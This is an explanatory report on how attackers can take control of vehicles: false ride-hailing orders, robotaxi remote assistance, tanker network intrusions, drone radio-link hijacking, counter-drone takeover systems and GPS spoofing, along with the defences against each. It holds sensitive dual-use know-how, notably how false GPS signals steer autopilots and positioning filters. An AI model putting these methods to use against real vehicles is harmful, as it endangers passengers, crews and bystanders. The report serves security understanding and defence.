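On 1 September 2022 dozens of Moscow taxis drove to the same part of the city and got stuck in a traffic jam. Hackers had placed false orders through Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest ride-hailing service. People using the name of the hacker collective Anonymous claimed responsibility. Yandex said that the drivers lost about 40 minutes and that it had changed its software to detect such attacks.

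The hackers chose where dozens of taxis went by giving their drivers false information, without accessing any of the cars' computers. But their control ended once the taxis arrived, because a driver who finds no passenger leaves as soon as traffic allows. The drivers also would not have followed an order to drive into a building.

Driverless taxis can also be directed by setting their destination, and they have no driver to become suspicious. As a prank in 2025, about 50 people in San Francisco all ordered cars from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, to one dead-end street. The cars queued there and left after about ten minutes when nobody got in, and Waymo stopped accepting trips near the street until the next morning. The pranksters used ordinary accounts, so someone in control of Waymo's dispatch server could presumably send many more cars and keep them there longer.

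This weakens the trade-off considerably, because one short order per car is enough to move a fleet. But the cars would still drive by their own rules, stopping at red lights and for pedestrians. An attacker could use them to block a street, or perhaps to carry something an accomplice had put inside. To make them hit something, the attacker would have to change the driving software.

### What remote staff can do to a robotaxi

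Robotaxi companies employ people who help the cars from a distance. At Waymo, they mostly answer questions sent by the cars. When a car's software cannot determine whether a road is closed, for example, it sends camera images and a question to a staff member, who answers or suggests a path. The software keeps driving the car and can reject a suggestion it assesses as unsafe.

An intruder at one of these desks could give bad advice that might send a car down the wrong street or leave it waiting at a junction, but the car would still brake for an obstacle. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that a separate team could also move a stopped car forward at about 2 miles per hour to clear a lane, and that the company had used this ability only in training.

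Other companies allow direct remote driving. Tesla has said that its staff can drive a robotaxi remotely at low speed as a last resort. Vay, a German company that rents out cars in Las Vegas, depends on remote driving. Its employees sit at desks with a wheel and pedals and drive each empty car to the customer, who then takes over. A hijacker who took over one of these desks could steer a car at road speed using live video. But each desk controls only one car at a time, so controlling many cars would require many drivers or software that could replace them. The connection also has to stay fast and reliable, and the car needs a way to stop safely if the connection drops.

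### When the support fails

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in the road, some in the middle of junctions. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

The cars could still drive during the power cut. Waymo said that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. But the cars sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. With so many lights out at once, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer, and the cars waited. In its February letter, Waymo said it had about 70 such staff on duty at any time for around 3,000 cars, which is enough only if few cars need help at once. After the power cut, it began giving its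 cars information about outages so that they could proceed with less help.

A comparable failure happened in China without a power cut. On 31 March 2026 at least 100 robotaxis operated by the technology company Baidu stopped in the streets of Wuhan, stranding passengers, some on fast elevated roads. Police attributed the failure to a system malfunction and reported no injuries.

Both cases suggest that a robotaxi fleet stops when its support fails. An attacker who wants to block roads may therefore need only to overload or disconnect that support, without hijacking any car. The same dependence is a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants to use the cars. A cyberattack that blacks out a city also puts out its traffic lights and can take down its mobile network, so it may immobilise the fleet the attacker planned to use for physical force afterwards. Waymo's changes should make its cars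 less dependent on staff in a blackout, which is good for traffic but would also leave a hijacker with more working cars.

### The oil tankers of 2026

Ships' engines and navigation equipment are increasingly connected to networks too. On August 21 and 24, 2026, the FBI and the US Coast Guard boarded two foreign-flagged oil tankers in the Gulf of Mexico after signs that hackers had broken into the ships' networks. AP's *FBI and Coast Guard boarded US-bound oil tankers* (2026) quotes the agencies' joint statement that there were no reports of "operational disruptions, vessel instability, physical danger to crews, or environmental impacts".

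One of the ships was the *VL Prosperity*, a fully loaded supertanker bound for Galveston, Texas. In October, unnamed US officials told Bloomberg that investigators had found evidence of hackers in its propulsion system. According to the story, which Claims Journal republished as *Hackers Breached Propulsion System of US-Bound Oil Tanker* (2026), the access was temporary, and it was unclear how long it had lasted or what the hackers could have controlled. The officials did not claim that anyone had reached the navigation or steering.

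Mehr, an Iranian news outlet backed by a government then in a military conflict with the United States, gave a more dramatic account. According to *Coast Guard, FBI boarded tanker after attack by ‘foreign cyber actors’* (Greig, 2026), Mehr reported that the ship lost communications for 30 hours. A crew member told Mehr that the attackers had raised the engine speed and disabled the fuel and engine-oil tank. If this is true, the attack disrupted the ship's operation, which is hard to reconcile with the agencies' statement. Mehr also put the attack in the Strait of Gibraltar on 7 August, whereas the officials described a breach as the tanker approached Texas. There may have been more than one intrusion, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

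The evidence about other ships is weaker. Bloomberg's *Another Tanker Suffers Failure as Crew Suspect Cyber Attack* (2026) describes a gas tanker sailing from the United States to Europe whose crew only suspected a cyberattack. By September US agencies were tracking cyber threats against nearly 20 ships around the world, but a threat to a ship's network does not mean that an attacker can control its engine.

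Svante Einarsson, head of cyber security at the ship advisory firm DNV, told Bloomberg that most vessels have other systems their crews can fall back on. A crew that notices the engine malfunctioning can therefore often regain control if it has time. It usually would in open sea, but a loaded supertanker in a narrow channel can need more room to stop than it has.

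## Taking over a drone's radio link

A small drone's pilot usually controls it over a single command link, and there is no crew aboard to intervene, so someone who takes over that link can fly the drone.

A drone has to distinguish its own controller's signal from the many other radio signals around it. When the owner pairs the two devices, they both store a shared identifier, a secret number or both. After that, the drone acts only on messages that carry the right identifier or that it can decode with the secret. Many links also hop between frequencies many times a second, in an order that both devices calculate from the shared identifier or secret.

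How well this keeps strangers out depends on the design. Anyone listening can copy an identifier that the controller sends unencrypted, but a long secret key that encrypts or signs every message is very hard to guess. Some drones barely check where commands come from. For example, MAVLink, the message format of many open-source drones, supports signing each command, but signing is off by default.

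In a takeover, the drone keeps flying but follows commands from a new controller. Jamming only cuts the link, and the drone then does whatever its owner preset for that case, typically hovering, landing or returning to its take-off point.

### Weak links on hobby drones

In December 2013, days after Amazon said it planned to deliver parcels by drone, the security researcher Samy Kamkar released SkyJack, a program that took over drones made by the French company Parrot. These drones ran an open Wi-Fi network and took commands from a device that joined it. Kamkar mounted a computer running SkyJack on his own drone so that he could use it to find others. He told Rash (2013), in an interview for eWEEK, that stealing a drone in flight was easy and cheap if its designers had left out strong security. The method worked only within Wi-Fi range, and Infosecurity Magazine's *SkyJack* reported that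 makes other than Parrot were not vulnerable to it at the time.

Three years later, Jonathan Andersson of the security company Trend Micro took over DSMx, a radio link designed specifically for remote control. Hobbyists use it to fly model aircraft and drones and to steer model cars and boats. DSIAC's *Icarus Software-Defined Radio Hijacks Wide-Band Frequency-Agile Drone Control Systems* (2016) puts the number of owners in the millions. DSMx hops between frequencies and relies on a shared secret, but the secret was weak enough for Andersson's device, Icarus, to find by trial and error. Engadget's *'Icarus' machine can commandeer a drone mid-flight* (2016) reports that Icarus gave the attacker full control of the flight, which a jammer cannot do. Icarus could also tell individual drones apart by their signals, so IAPP's *Researcher presents unique counter-drone tech* describes it as a defence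 against unwanted drones.

In 2022 the security firm NCC Group found a similar weakness in ExpressLRS, an open-source radio link popular with people who build racing drones. The identifier that tied a receiver to its controller gave too little protection against eavesdroppers. NCC Group said that an attacker could gain full control, but that a drone already in the air would probably crash. Taking over a link in flight is therefore harder than getting the receiver to accept a stranger's commands, because the drone has to stay stable while two controllers compete for it.

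### The study of DJI drones

The Chinese company DJI had 94% of the consumer drone market in 2021, so a weakness in its link would affect far more drones than one in Parrot's. *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues, 2023) reported 16 security flaws in DJI equipment. It reported that an attacker could trigger 14 of them remotely and could crash a drone in flight.

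"Remotely" here means only that the harmful commands reached the drone through its paired controller. A device attached to the controller sent it the commands, and the controller passed them on over its normal link to the drone. The researchers considered one attacker who only listens to the drone's radio signals, and another who has access to the drone, its controller or the phone that the pilot plugs into the controller. They did not consider a stranger who takes over the drone with a separate radio.

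The team found most of the flaws by sending the equipment about 7.8 million automatically generated commands and watching for crashes or unexpected changes in the pilot's app. Some commands made the flight computer restart, which would make a flying drone fall. Another changed a serial number that DJI had described as permanent. Others gave the researchers deep access to the drone's software, which an attacker could use to remove its speed limits or no-fly zones. According to the paper, someone who had taken over the pilot's phone could "control or crash the drone", but the experiments demonstrated only crashes and altered settings, not flying a drone to a chosen place.

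DJI drones constantly broadcast their own position and their pilot's. DJI had said that it encrypted this information, but the researchers read it with cheap equipment, so an attacker could locate both the drone and its pilot just by listening. DJI later corrected its statement about encryption, and it fixed the 16 flaws, as Ruhr University Bochum (2023) confirmed in an updated press release.

In the most relevant later study, the American security firm OnDefend tested two newer DJI models, the Air 3S and the Matrice 4E, between October 2025 and March 2026. Its tests included recording and resending radio signals and injecting false ones. DJI quotes the firm's conclusion that it found "no viable pathways for hijacking or weaponization". OnDefend reported ten low-risk problems and nothing more serious. DJI commissioned the work and was using it to appeal against American restrictions on its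 products, although it says the testers bought the drones from shops and dealers without telling it first. The results are good evidence that these two models have no easily exploited flaw like Parrot's open Wi-Fi, but they can't rule out a flaw that someone with more time or secret knowledge could use.

Other researchers look for weaknesses in the drone's software rather than its radio link. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) is about automatically finding logic errors in open-source autopilots. Such an error could make a drone respond dangerously to a command even if the link accepts commands only from the rightful pilot.

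### Takeover as a product

Security companies now sell radio takeover systems to police forces and armies. The best-known is probably EnforceAir, from the Israeli company D-Fend Solutions. According to the company, EnforceAir picks up a drone's signals, identifies its make, model and serial number, locates both the drone and its pilot, and distinguishes authorised drones from intruders. If the drone is an intruder, the company says, the operator taps a tablet, and EnforceAir takes control, keeps the pilot from regaining it, and flies the drone along a safe route to a landing place chosen in advance.

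Only the full takeover lets the operator steer the drone, but D-Fend also lists two weaker options. One disconnects the pilot and leaves the drone to follow its own preset rule, and the other jams all drones in a selected area at short range. Another company, Sentrycs, sells a system that also reads a drone's control link and lands the drone in a set spot, according to CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?*.

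Taking over a drone's radio link is attractive above a crowd because shooting down or jamming the drone could bring it down on spectators. Jamming can also disrupt the many other radios in a full stadium.

D-Fend says EnforceAir can handle several drones at once, work in places full of other radio signals and take over some home-built links. In its description, the company doesn't give a success rate or list the models EnforceAir can capture. It also sells a version with radar and jamming, and says the radar provides coverage "beyond cyber", which suggests it expects to meet drones that its takeover system cannot detect or control.

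The public has learned little from official tests. D-Fend Solutions (2023) announced that America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would test EnforceAir at Atlantic City's airport. The company's chairman later called an FAA evaluation of a newer version "a significant milestone" (everything RF, *FAA Ensures D-Fend Solutions' Counter-drone Technology for Use at Air Ports*). The FAA ran these tests as part of a plan to allow counter-drone equipment in the national airspace. They may therefore have measured mainly whether the equipment interferes with aviation, and a good result would not show how often it captures a drone.

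The makers' claims are also hard to reconcile with OnDefend's finding. A takeover system that couldn't capture DJI drones would be little use to a police force, since so many intruders fly them. The makers may know of weaknesses that OnDefend missed, or their systems may work much better against older models than against the two it tested. Both DJI and the takeover companies have a commercial interest in the answer, and neither has published enough to settle the question.

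### The 2026 World Cup

The 2026 World Cup was a large public test of American counter-drone equipment. FLYING reported that host states bought devices ranging from nets to radio takeover systems. Officials later said they had detected nearly 1,600 drones in restricted airspace around the American venues and seized more than 700, according to The Drone Girl's *700+ drones seized at World Cup* (2026).

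Not all of the 700 drones were taken over by radio. Officers intercepted some in the air and took others from the people holding them, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *More than 300 drones have been seized since start of World Cup* (2026), although the FBI's director said in a U.S. Department of Transportation statement that his agency and its partners "took down" 700, which suggests that all of them were flying. Some forces also had jammers, including police in Kansas City, who carried "drone guns" that block signals, according to Small Wars Journal's *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (2026). Officials do not appear to have published a separate count of takeovers.

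Lieutenant James Hockler, who runs the US Coast Guard's counter-drone programme, has given the clearest official description of a takeover. The Coast Guard protected World Cup matches in the Boston and San Francisco areas. In *Coast Guard is providing key counter-drone defense for World Cup*, Seck (2026) quotes him as saying that its equipment could force a drone to land "at a particular location" or send it back to its pilot. Landing a drone at a chosen place requires steering it, but sending it back may not, because many drones return by themselves when they lose their signal.

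Even where such equipment was available, the defence relied heavily on people on the ground. *One day protecting the World Cup* (Murray, 2026) describes a drone that flew straight towards the stadium in Santa Clara at the end of a match between Algeria and Jordan. A Coast Guard operator kept the drone away from the stadium while police drove towards it, and within four minutes officers had found the drone and its pilot, who wanted a video of the match. Murray does not say how the operator kept it away. CSIS judged during the tournament that the American defences had so far faced only hobbyists.

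### Legal permission to hijack

Taking over someone else's drone is normally a crime in the United States, even for the police. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) lists the laws that police risked breaking. Reading the control signals could count as wiretapping, entering the drone's systems could count as computer fraud, and federal law forbids seizing or destroying an aircraft.

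In 2018, Congress exempted the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security from these laws so they could protect certain sites. The current text, the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, lets them "seize or exercise control" of a drone without the owner's consent, as a separate power from disrupting the link, confiscating the drone or destroying it. The exemption covers the ban on aircraft piracy, among other laws.

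State and local police had no such power until Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act in December 2025. The detailed rules took effect only on 1 July 2026, in the middle of the World Cup, so about 60 local officers worked as temporary federal officers during the opening weeks. Under the rules, officers must complete a two-week FBI course before they may take over or disable a drone. They may use only equipment on an official list, and they must notify the FAA within five minutes of switching it on for that purpose. By 1 July the FBI had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies. The federal and local powers both expire in late 2031.

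Radio regulation was another obstacle. In May 2026 the FCC, which decides what radio equipment companies may sell in the United States, wrote that its rules provided no way to test or authorise equipment like EnforceAir. The legal exemptions do not cover private companies, so a stadium's owner still cannot legally take over a drone above the pitch. The law probably does little to stop criminals, but it limits who can openly buy the equipment.

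### What Ukraine shows about the limits

The war in Ukraine is a much harder test than a football tournament, because both armies keep changing their drones to defeat the other side's equipment. A takeover system has to recognise a link before it can imitate the controller, so its makers have to study each new model, and a drone maker can undo their work with a software update. D-Fend therefore promises continuous updates of its own. Schiller and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody could analyse a closed system such as a DJI drone without a lot of manual work. AI may have made that work much faster since then, which would help both hijackers and the companies trying to keep up with new drones.

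Soldiers on both sides have flown large numbers of DJI drones, often with altered software that stops them from broadcasting the pilot's position. That broadcast may have been a greater danger to the soldiers than any takeover, since it lets the enemy fire at the pilot. Workshops build many of the small attack drones from hobby parts, including ExpressLRS radios, and change the frequencies or the software when losses rise. An attacker who knows the standard version of a link may not be able to control the altered one, and good encryption can keep out even an attacker who understands the link completely.

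Distance also limits takeover. Taking over a drone requires receiving its signal and then sending one strong enough to compete with the pilot's. A defender beside the drone's target has an advantage, because the drone gets closer to the defender as it flies away from its pilot. Someone trying to take over drones across a whole city would need many transmitters.

Jamming works better than hijacking against unfamiliar links, because it requires knowing the frequencies but not the secret. In 2023 researchers at RUSI, a London defence institute, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and described Russian electronic warfare as a major cause. Russian industry has claimed that one of its jamming systems, Shipovnik-Aero, can also take control of drones, but there seems to be no public evidence of how often it does so.

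Some drones have no radio link to take over. From 2024 Russia, and then Ukraine, used growing numbers of drones that unreel a thin optical fibre behind them, often for 10 kilometres or more. The fibre carries the pilot's commands and the camera's pictures, so a hijacker cannot take control by radio. The spool adds weight and the fibre can snag or break, but cutting it disconnects the pilot without giving anyone else control. Other drones fly without a link for all or part of their flight. A basic long-range attack drone follows a route that its crew programmed before launch, and some smaller drones can lock on to a target and finish the approach alone. False navigation signals may still mislead a drone that relies on satellite navigation.

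An ordinary mobile network can also carry a drone's commands. During Operation Spider's Web in June 2025, Ukraine launched small drones from hiding places inside Russia and hit strategic bombers. The pilots reportedly controlled them over Russian mobile networks. A system that searches for known drone signals could easily miss a link that looks like phone traffic.

Armies adopted fibre-optic control mainly to escape jamming, so its spread is only weak evidence about radio takeover. Neither side has regularly shown enemy drones that it landed intact by radio, which seems to be stronger evidence. Both would have good reason to keep a working method secret, but a method used daily along such a long front would be hard to hide.

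### Landing a drone or using it

Soldiers in Ukraine collect enemy drones that have crashed or landed, repair them, replace or reset the electronics, and fly them again. With the drone in hand, they can pair it with their own controller, as its first owner did. There seems to be no well-documented case of someone taking over a drone in flight by radio and then completing their own mission with it.

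The lack of cases may be due more to the captors' aims than to the technology. Police want the drone on the ground, and a soldier has little reason to keep flying an aircraft that may carry a live explosive. If D-Fend's description is accurate, its system can already give a captured drone a new route, which the drone's own autopilot then flies. The same ability could presumably send a camera drone to film something else, or a delivery drone to a different address, as long as the battery lasted. A longer trip would be less certain, because once the drone left the range of the captor's transmitter, it might follow its rule for a lost signal and fly back to where its owner launched it.

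A radio takeover also requires a transmitter near the drone, so a distant attacker would need an accomplice or a machine already in place. The DJI study suggests that an attacker could instead take over the phone attached to the pilot's controller, which is already within range and paired with the drone. Malicious software could spread to many pilots' phones at once, although DJI has fixed the flaws the study found. The attacker could also use each drone only while its pilot was flying it, and the pilot would usually be close enough to see it go the wrong way.

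## Steering vehicles with false satellite signals

Good encryption can keep a stranger off a drone's command link, but it does not protect the drone's satellite receiver. Many drones, ships and self-driving cars depend on satellite receivers to determine their position. In GPS spoofing, a hijacker sends the receiver false signals, and the vehicle's own autopilot or crew steers it off course to correct an error that does not exist.

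### How a false position moves a real vehicle

Each GPS satellite constantly broadcasts the time and its position from about 20,000 kilometres up. The receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies this by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three distances would fix the receiver's position if its clock were perfect. But a clock error of a millionth of a second changes every distance by 300 metres, so the receiver uses a fourth satellite to work out the error.

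Anyone who can make the signals seem to arrive earlier or later can change the computed position. This is possible with civil GPS because the signals' format is public, nothing in them proves that a satellite sent them, and they are so weak on the ground that a small transmitter nearby can overpower them (Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues, 2021, *SemperFi*). The receiver then follows the stronger signal. The American military encrypts its GPS signals, which makes them much harder to imitate.

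Suppose a drone is hovering over a fixed point when false satellite signals make its receiver report that it has drifted 10 metres north. The autopilot flies 10 metres south to correct this, then stops because the receiver now reports that the drone is back in place. In general, the autopilot's correction moves the drone off target by the same distance as the error in the reported position, but in the opposite direction. A hijacker who changes the error gradually can lead the drone away.

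To steer a drone to a chosen place, the hijacker has to know where it really is at every moment, because the false signals have to represent its true position plus an offset. If the hijacker keeps transmitting the same false position, too far north, the drone flies south to correct the error, but its measured position doesn't change, so it keeps flying south. This may still be enough to crash the drone or drive it away.

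### The helicopter and the yacht

In June 2012, Todd Humphreys's team at the University of Texas at Austin tested false satellite signals on a drone at the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys describe the test in *Drone Hack* (2012). An unmodified helicopter drone about five feet long, similar to those used by police, hovered 60 feet above the ground, and the team transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away. The false signals took over the drone's receiver at once. When they indicated that the drone was moving in one direction, it flew in the other. In the last three runs, the signals indicated that the drone was rising, and it dropped towards the ground. A safety pilot stood by to keep it from drifting out of control.

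The drone dropped even though it measured its height with an altimeter and did not use the height reported by GPS. Its software also used the vertical speed from GPS to predict its height, and the false speed was enough to make the estimate wrong. A second sensor therefore gives little protection if the software combines its readings with false ones without checking whether they agree.

UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls this the first known unequivocal demonstration of commandeering a drone with false GPS signals. Iran had claimed to have done this to an American RQ-170 drone in 2011, but had not proved it. Shepard and colleagues described their result more modestly, as short-term control in three dimensions. Their false signals had broken the autopilot's control loop, so a person had to close it by tracking the drone's true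 position to within metres. Fine control would also require a model of how the autopilot reacts and an estimate of the position it is steering towards. They concluded that it is difficult to control a drone precisely this way, although not to make it crash.

Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014), in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, distinguished capturing a drone from controlling it. A hijacker has captured a drone once they can set the position and speed that its navigation system computes. They must then use those false readings to control where it goes. In simulations, the team could lead a drone far from its flight plan without setting off alarms, but they called their control in the field test rudimentary.

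In June 2013 the team tried a slower target, an $80 million yacht called the *White Rose of Drachs*. According to UT Austin, the team wanted to measure how difficult such an attack is at sea and how easily the ship's instruments could detect it. Bhatti and Humphreys report in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that the transmitter was on the yacht, along with an antenna that still received the genuine signals, so the team always knew the yacht's true position.

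The false signals made the 65-metre yacht seem to drift slowly sideways, as if in an ocean current. The captain corrected for the drift, and each correction took the yacht further off course in the opposite direction. He kept its apparent position within 200 metres of the planned line, but the yacht was actually moving to a parallel line about 700 metres away, as the team had intended. This counts as steering, although the team was aboard the yacht and had the captain's cooperation.

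Bhatti and Humphreys later ran the recorded data through a detector that compared the GPS position with the compass heading and the ship's assumed speed. The detector missed the slow first stage of the attack, which took the yacht 200 metres off course. It caught the faster second stage in time in four of five trials, which differed only in when the checks took place.

They also calculated how likely a ship would be to reach a dangerous position before such a detector, set to give one false alarm a month, noticed the attack. For the worst attack they considered, the chance was over 90% if danger began within 400 metres of the ship's course, about 67% at 3 kilometres, and close to zero at 7 kilometres or more. Such a detector would therefore give little protection in a narrow channel, although crews are also most likely to navigate by sight there.

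Crews can overlook visible signs that they are off course, however. In 1995 an antenna cable came loose on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, and its GPS unit began estimating the position from heading and speed alone. The crew did not notice, mistook one buoy for another and ignored the absence of a second buoy. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, 31 kilometres off course. Bhatti and Humphreys point out that a deliberate attack would be harder to notice, since the GPS unit would seem to be working normally.

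### Consumer drones

Many later drone experiments took place under easier conditions. *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (Kumar, Kasbekar and Maity, 2022) lists seven published attacks on civilian drones. Most of the drones were hovering or on the ground, and four experiments took place indoors or in a laboratory, where no genuine signals competed with the false ones. All seven targeted receivers that used only GPS, whereas many newer receivers also use Russian, Chinese or European satellites.

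Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Tractor Beam*, wanted to push dangerous drones away from places such as airports, because a jammed drone may just hover. They tested their attack on two DJI models and one from Parrot, and simulated it on a fourth drone, the 3DR Solo. They could make each drone fly in a chosen direction. The largest errors were just under 20 degrees for the DJI Phantom 3, 3 degrees for the Phantom 4 and 10 degrees for the Parrot. An error of 20 degrees would put a drone about 35 metres to one side after 100 metres of flight. This is accurate enough to clear an airport, but landing a drone on a particular roof would require further corrections during the flight.

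The drones' safety rules helped the researchers because they were designed to handle poor reception rather than an attacker. When these drones lose GPS, they hover without it, and three of the four start using satellite signals again when reception returns, even if the new signals are false. The Solo compares its GPS speed with its motion sensors but allows brief disagreements, because reception among tall buildings is often poor and a drone that stopped using GPS at every disagreement would be of little use.

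Noh and colleagues criticise Kerns and colleagues for leaving such rules out of their model of a drone. They also say that the earlier method made a drone change direction unpredictably, which would be dangerous near buildings or aircraft. The method Noh and colleagues use depends on knowing how each type of drone navigates. With some navigation software, a hijacker can push a drone in only a few directions, so would have to steer it in zigzags.

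### Cars that combine several sensors

Self-driving cars are harder to deceive because they usually combine GPS with motion sensors and a laser scanner that matches the surroundings to a detailed map. Most such systems use some version of a Kalman filter, which first predicts the car's position from its motion and then corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measured position − prediction)

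In the simplest case, K is a number between 0 and 1. It is larger when the software estimates more error in its prediction or less error in the measurement. The software also limits or discards measurements that are too far from its prediction. One false GPS reading should therefore have little effect.

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested GPS spoofing on positioning software from Baidu, the Chinese robotaxi operator. They added false GPS positions to sensor data recorded on real drives rather than spoofing a moving car. Even the strongest attacks they could calculate moved the estimated position by less than 50 centimetres in 71% of cases. Driving the car off the road would take a shift of more than 90 centimetres, and putting it in the oncoming lane would take about 2.4 metres.

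In some of the remaining cases, the attack began when the software's position estimate was unusually uncertain. K was then large enough for the false GPS readings to pull the estimate towards them, and the error grew exponentially. Eventually, the software rejected the laser scanner's accurate positions because they were too far from its mistaken estimate.

Given two minutes, an attack that waited for such moments could force the car off the road at least 97% of the time and into the oncoming lane at least 91.3% of the time. These figures assume the best attack settings for each recording. When the researchers had to find the settings in advance, the rates fell to about 84% and 81%. The attacker would also have to follow the car and track its position precisely, perhaps with another self-driving car. They could only push the car left or right, which is enough to cause a crash but not to send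 it to a chosen destination.

### Swarms, pilots and drivers

A drone in a swarm also depends on its neighbours' receivers, because the drones tell each other where they are. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) simulated swarms in which false GPS signals shifted one drone's measured position by 5 or 10 metres. Its neighbours adjusted to keep the formation, and some hit an obstacle or each other. The misled drone avoided the collision, so an investigator might not suspect it. The more general of the team's two search programs found such attacks in an average of 60.2% of tests with one swarm algorithm and 86.5% with another. The attacks assume that the attacker knows the swarm's route and control software.

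*Drones in Distress* (Eldosouky, Ferdowsi and Saad, 2019) proposes that a misled drone work out its true position from nearby drones' positions and its distances to them. This reduced the risk of capture in simulations, but it requires enough nearby drones whose own position readings are correct.

When the vehicle has a crew, the hijacker has to deceive them too. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) put 30 student pilots in a simulated light aircraft and falsified some of its instruments. The students took 47 seconds on average to respond, and the most experienced group was about 10 seconds faster than the beginners. All of them seemed to suspect a faulty instrument at first. One scenario was meant to divert them to the wrong airport, but they could discover the error from the map, which the researchers could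 not falsify.

The experiment is better evidence of how confused pilots react than of what GPS spoofing can do. Two of the three scenarios falsified the airspeed, which real aircraft normally measure from air pressure, not GPS. The researchers also left out alarms and air traffic control, either of which might have warned the pilots.

Drivers may be easier to mislead than pilots, because they often follow navigation instructions in places they don't know. In 2018 a team led from Virginia Tech shifted a car's apparent position so that the turns on a false route also matched the real streets. Road tests with the team's own car showed that this could lead it to a destination the researchers had chosen. In a driving simulator, 95% of participants followed the directions to the wrong place without recognising the attack.

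### What armies have achieved

An army can benefit from false signals without steering anything, because it gains whenever an enemy drone misses its target. Ilie (2026), in *Cum au ajuns rachetele rusești să confunde Kievul cu Lima* ("How Russian missiles ended up confusing Kyiv with Lima"), reports that Ukraine is using electronic warfare to make up for a severe shortage of conventional air defences. In 2025 a Ukrainian unit called Night Watch told the news site 404 Media that it had made Kinzhal missiles compute a position in Peru. If this is true, the unit threw the missiles off course but did not choose where they came down.

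Ukraine's air force has published figures on Russian drone losses, but they do not count spoofed drones separately. Russia launched 728 drones on the night of 8–9 July 2025. The air force said that it shot down 296 and that another 415 disappeared from radar or were suppressed by electronic warfare. The 415 could include drones that were jammed rather than spoofed, as well as decoys that ran out of fuel. Later reports mostly give a single total for drones shot down and suppressed. There seems to be no official count for 2025 or 2026 of drones diverted by false signals.

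*Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) reports on a visit to a unit that relies largely on jamming. Some Russian drones turn back when they lose their signal, and the unit used this to keep them circling until they ran out of fuel. This disrupts the drones without hijacking them. The analyst Thomas Withington says in the article that any advantage in electronic warfare is temporary.

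Drones thrown off course can also cross borders. Poland's prime minister reported 19 violations of Polish airspace on the night of 9–10 September 2025. Belarus said electronic warfare had made the drones lose their way, but Poland considered the incursion deliberate. Estonian officials suspected Russian interference after a drone, probably Ukrainian, crashed in Estonia in August 2025. Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reports that Russian jamming and spoofing from Kaliningrad were affecting the flight paths of Ukrainian attack drones in November 2026.

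Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, made the clearest official statement about steering in December 2026, when he said that electronic warfare could neither shoot down nor redirect the drones attacking Kyiv, which instead hit whatever was near them (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) adds that the interference was forcing the drones to pick targets with their on-board systems. Diverting a drone over a city may therefore only change who gets hurt.

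At sea, too, false signals mostly cause confusion. Shen and colleagues cite an investigation that found 9,883 such incidents in Russia, affecting the navigation systems of 1,311 civilian ships. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground on a reef in the Red Sea, and the maritime analysts Windward blamed GPS interference. There is no sign that anyone targeted the ship or meant to steer it onto the reef.

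The yacht and the Virginia Tech car are the only real vehicles in these cases shown to follow a route to a place or line that someone else had chosen. Both were experiments with a person at the controls. Noh and colleagues sent three drone models in chosen directions, and the Texas team briefly did the same with its helicopter. The wartime incidents involve far more vehicles, but they show only that the vehicles went off course. If Iran's account of the RQ-170 were true, it would be the only hostile case of steering.

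### Defences and the effort per target

Motion sensors offer a check on GPS because false satellite signals do not affect them. But the sensors' small errors add up, so they cannot replace GPS for long. Sathaye and colleagues designed a receiver that uses them briefly. When the receiver suspects an attack, the drone makes a series of random turns. The hijacker cannot predict the turns, so the false signals do not match the movements the sensors record. The receiver can then identify the false signals and subtract them to recover the genuine ones. In most of the team's tests, it found its true position to within 20 metres, and it could do so in less than 10 seconds.

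Cameras can give a vehicle its position without satellite signals. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes Russian drones that compare the ground below with stored pictures, which makes them less dependent on satellites. *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* (UNITED24 Media) reports that Kyiv's two layers of interference block drones guided by GPS or radio, but autonomous ones still hit the city.

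Genuine signals come from satellites all over the sky, while false ones usually come from one transmitter. A receiver with several antennas can detect this difference or weaken signals from the suspicious direction. Russian long-range drones carry such antenna arrays. Bhatti and Humphreys thought a two-antenna system was promising for ships, where size and cost matter less, but Noh and colleagues found that consumer drones were too small for the arrays that cancel false signals.

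Signal authentication lets a receiver check that a message came from a satellite. Shepard and colleagues called for it in 2012, when proposals to add it to GPS had no dedicated funding. Europe's Galileo system began offering it as an operational service in July 2025. Each Galileo satellite sends its data with a code computed from a secret key, and releases the key a little later. A receiver can then check the code, but a forger would have needed the key before its release to produce a valid one. In August 2025, the United States launched an experimental satellite, partly to test a similar idea for GPS.

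Receivers need suitable software to check these codes, and the codes do not stop every attack. Sathaye and colleagues explain that someone can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them. The data would still be authentic, but the signals would arrive at the wrong time, and the receiver calculates its position from the arrival times.

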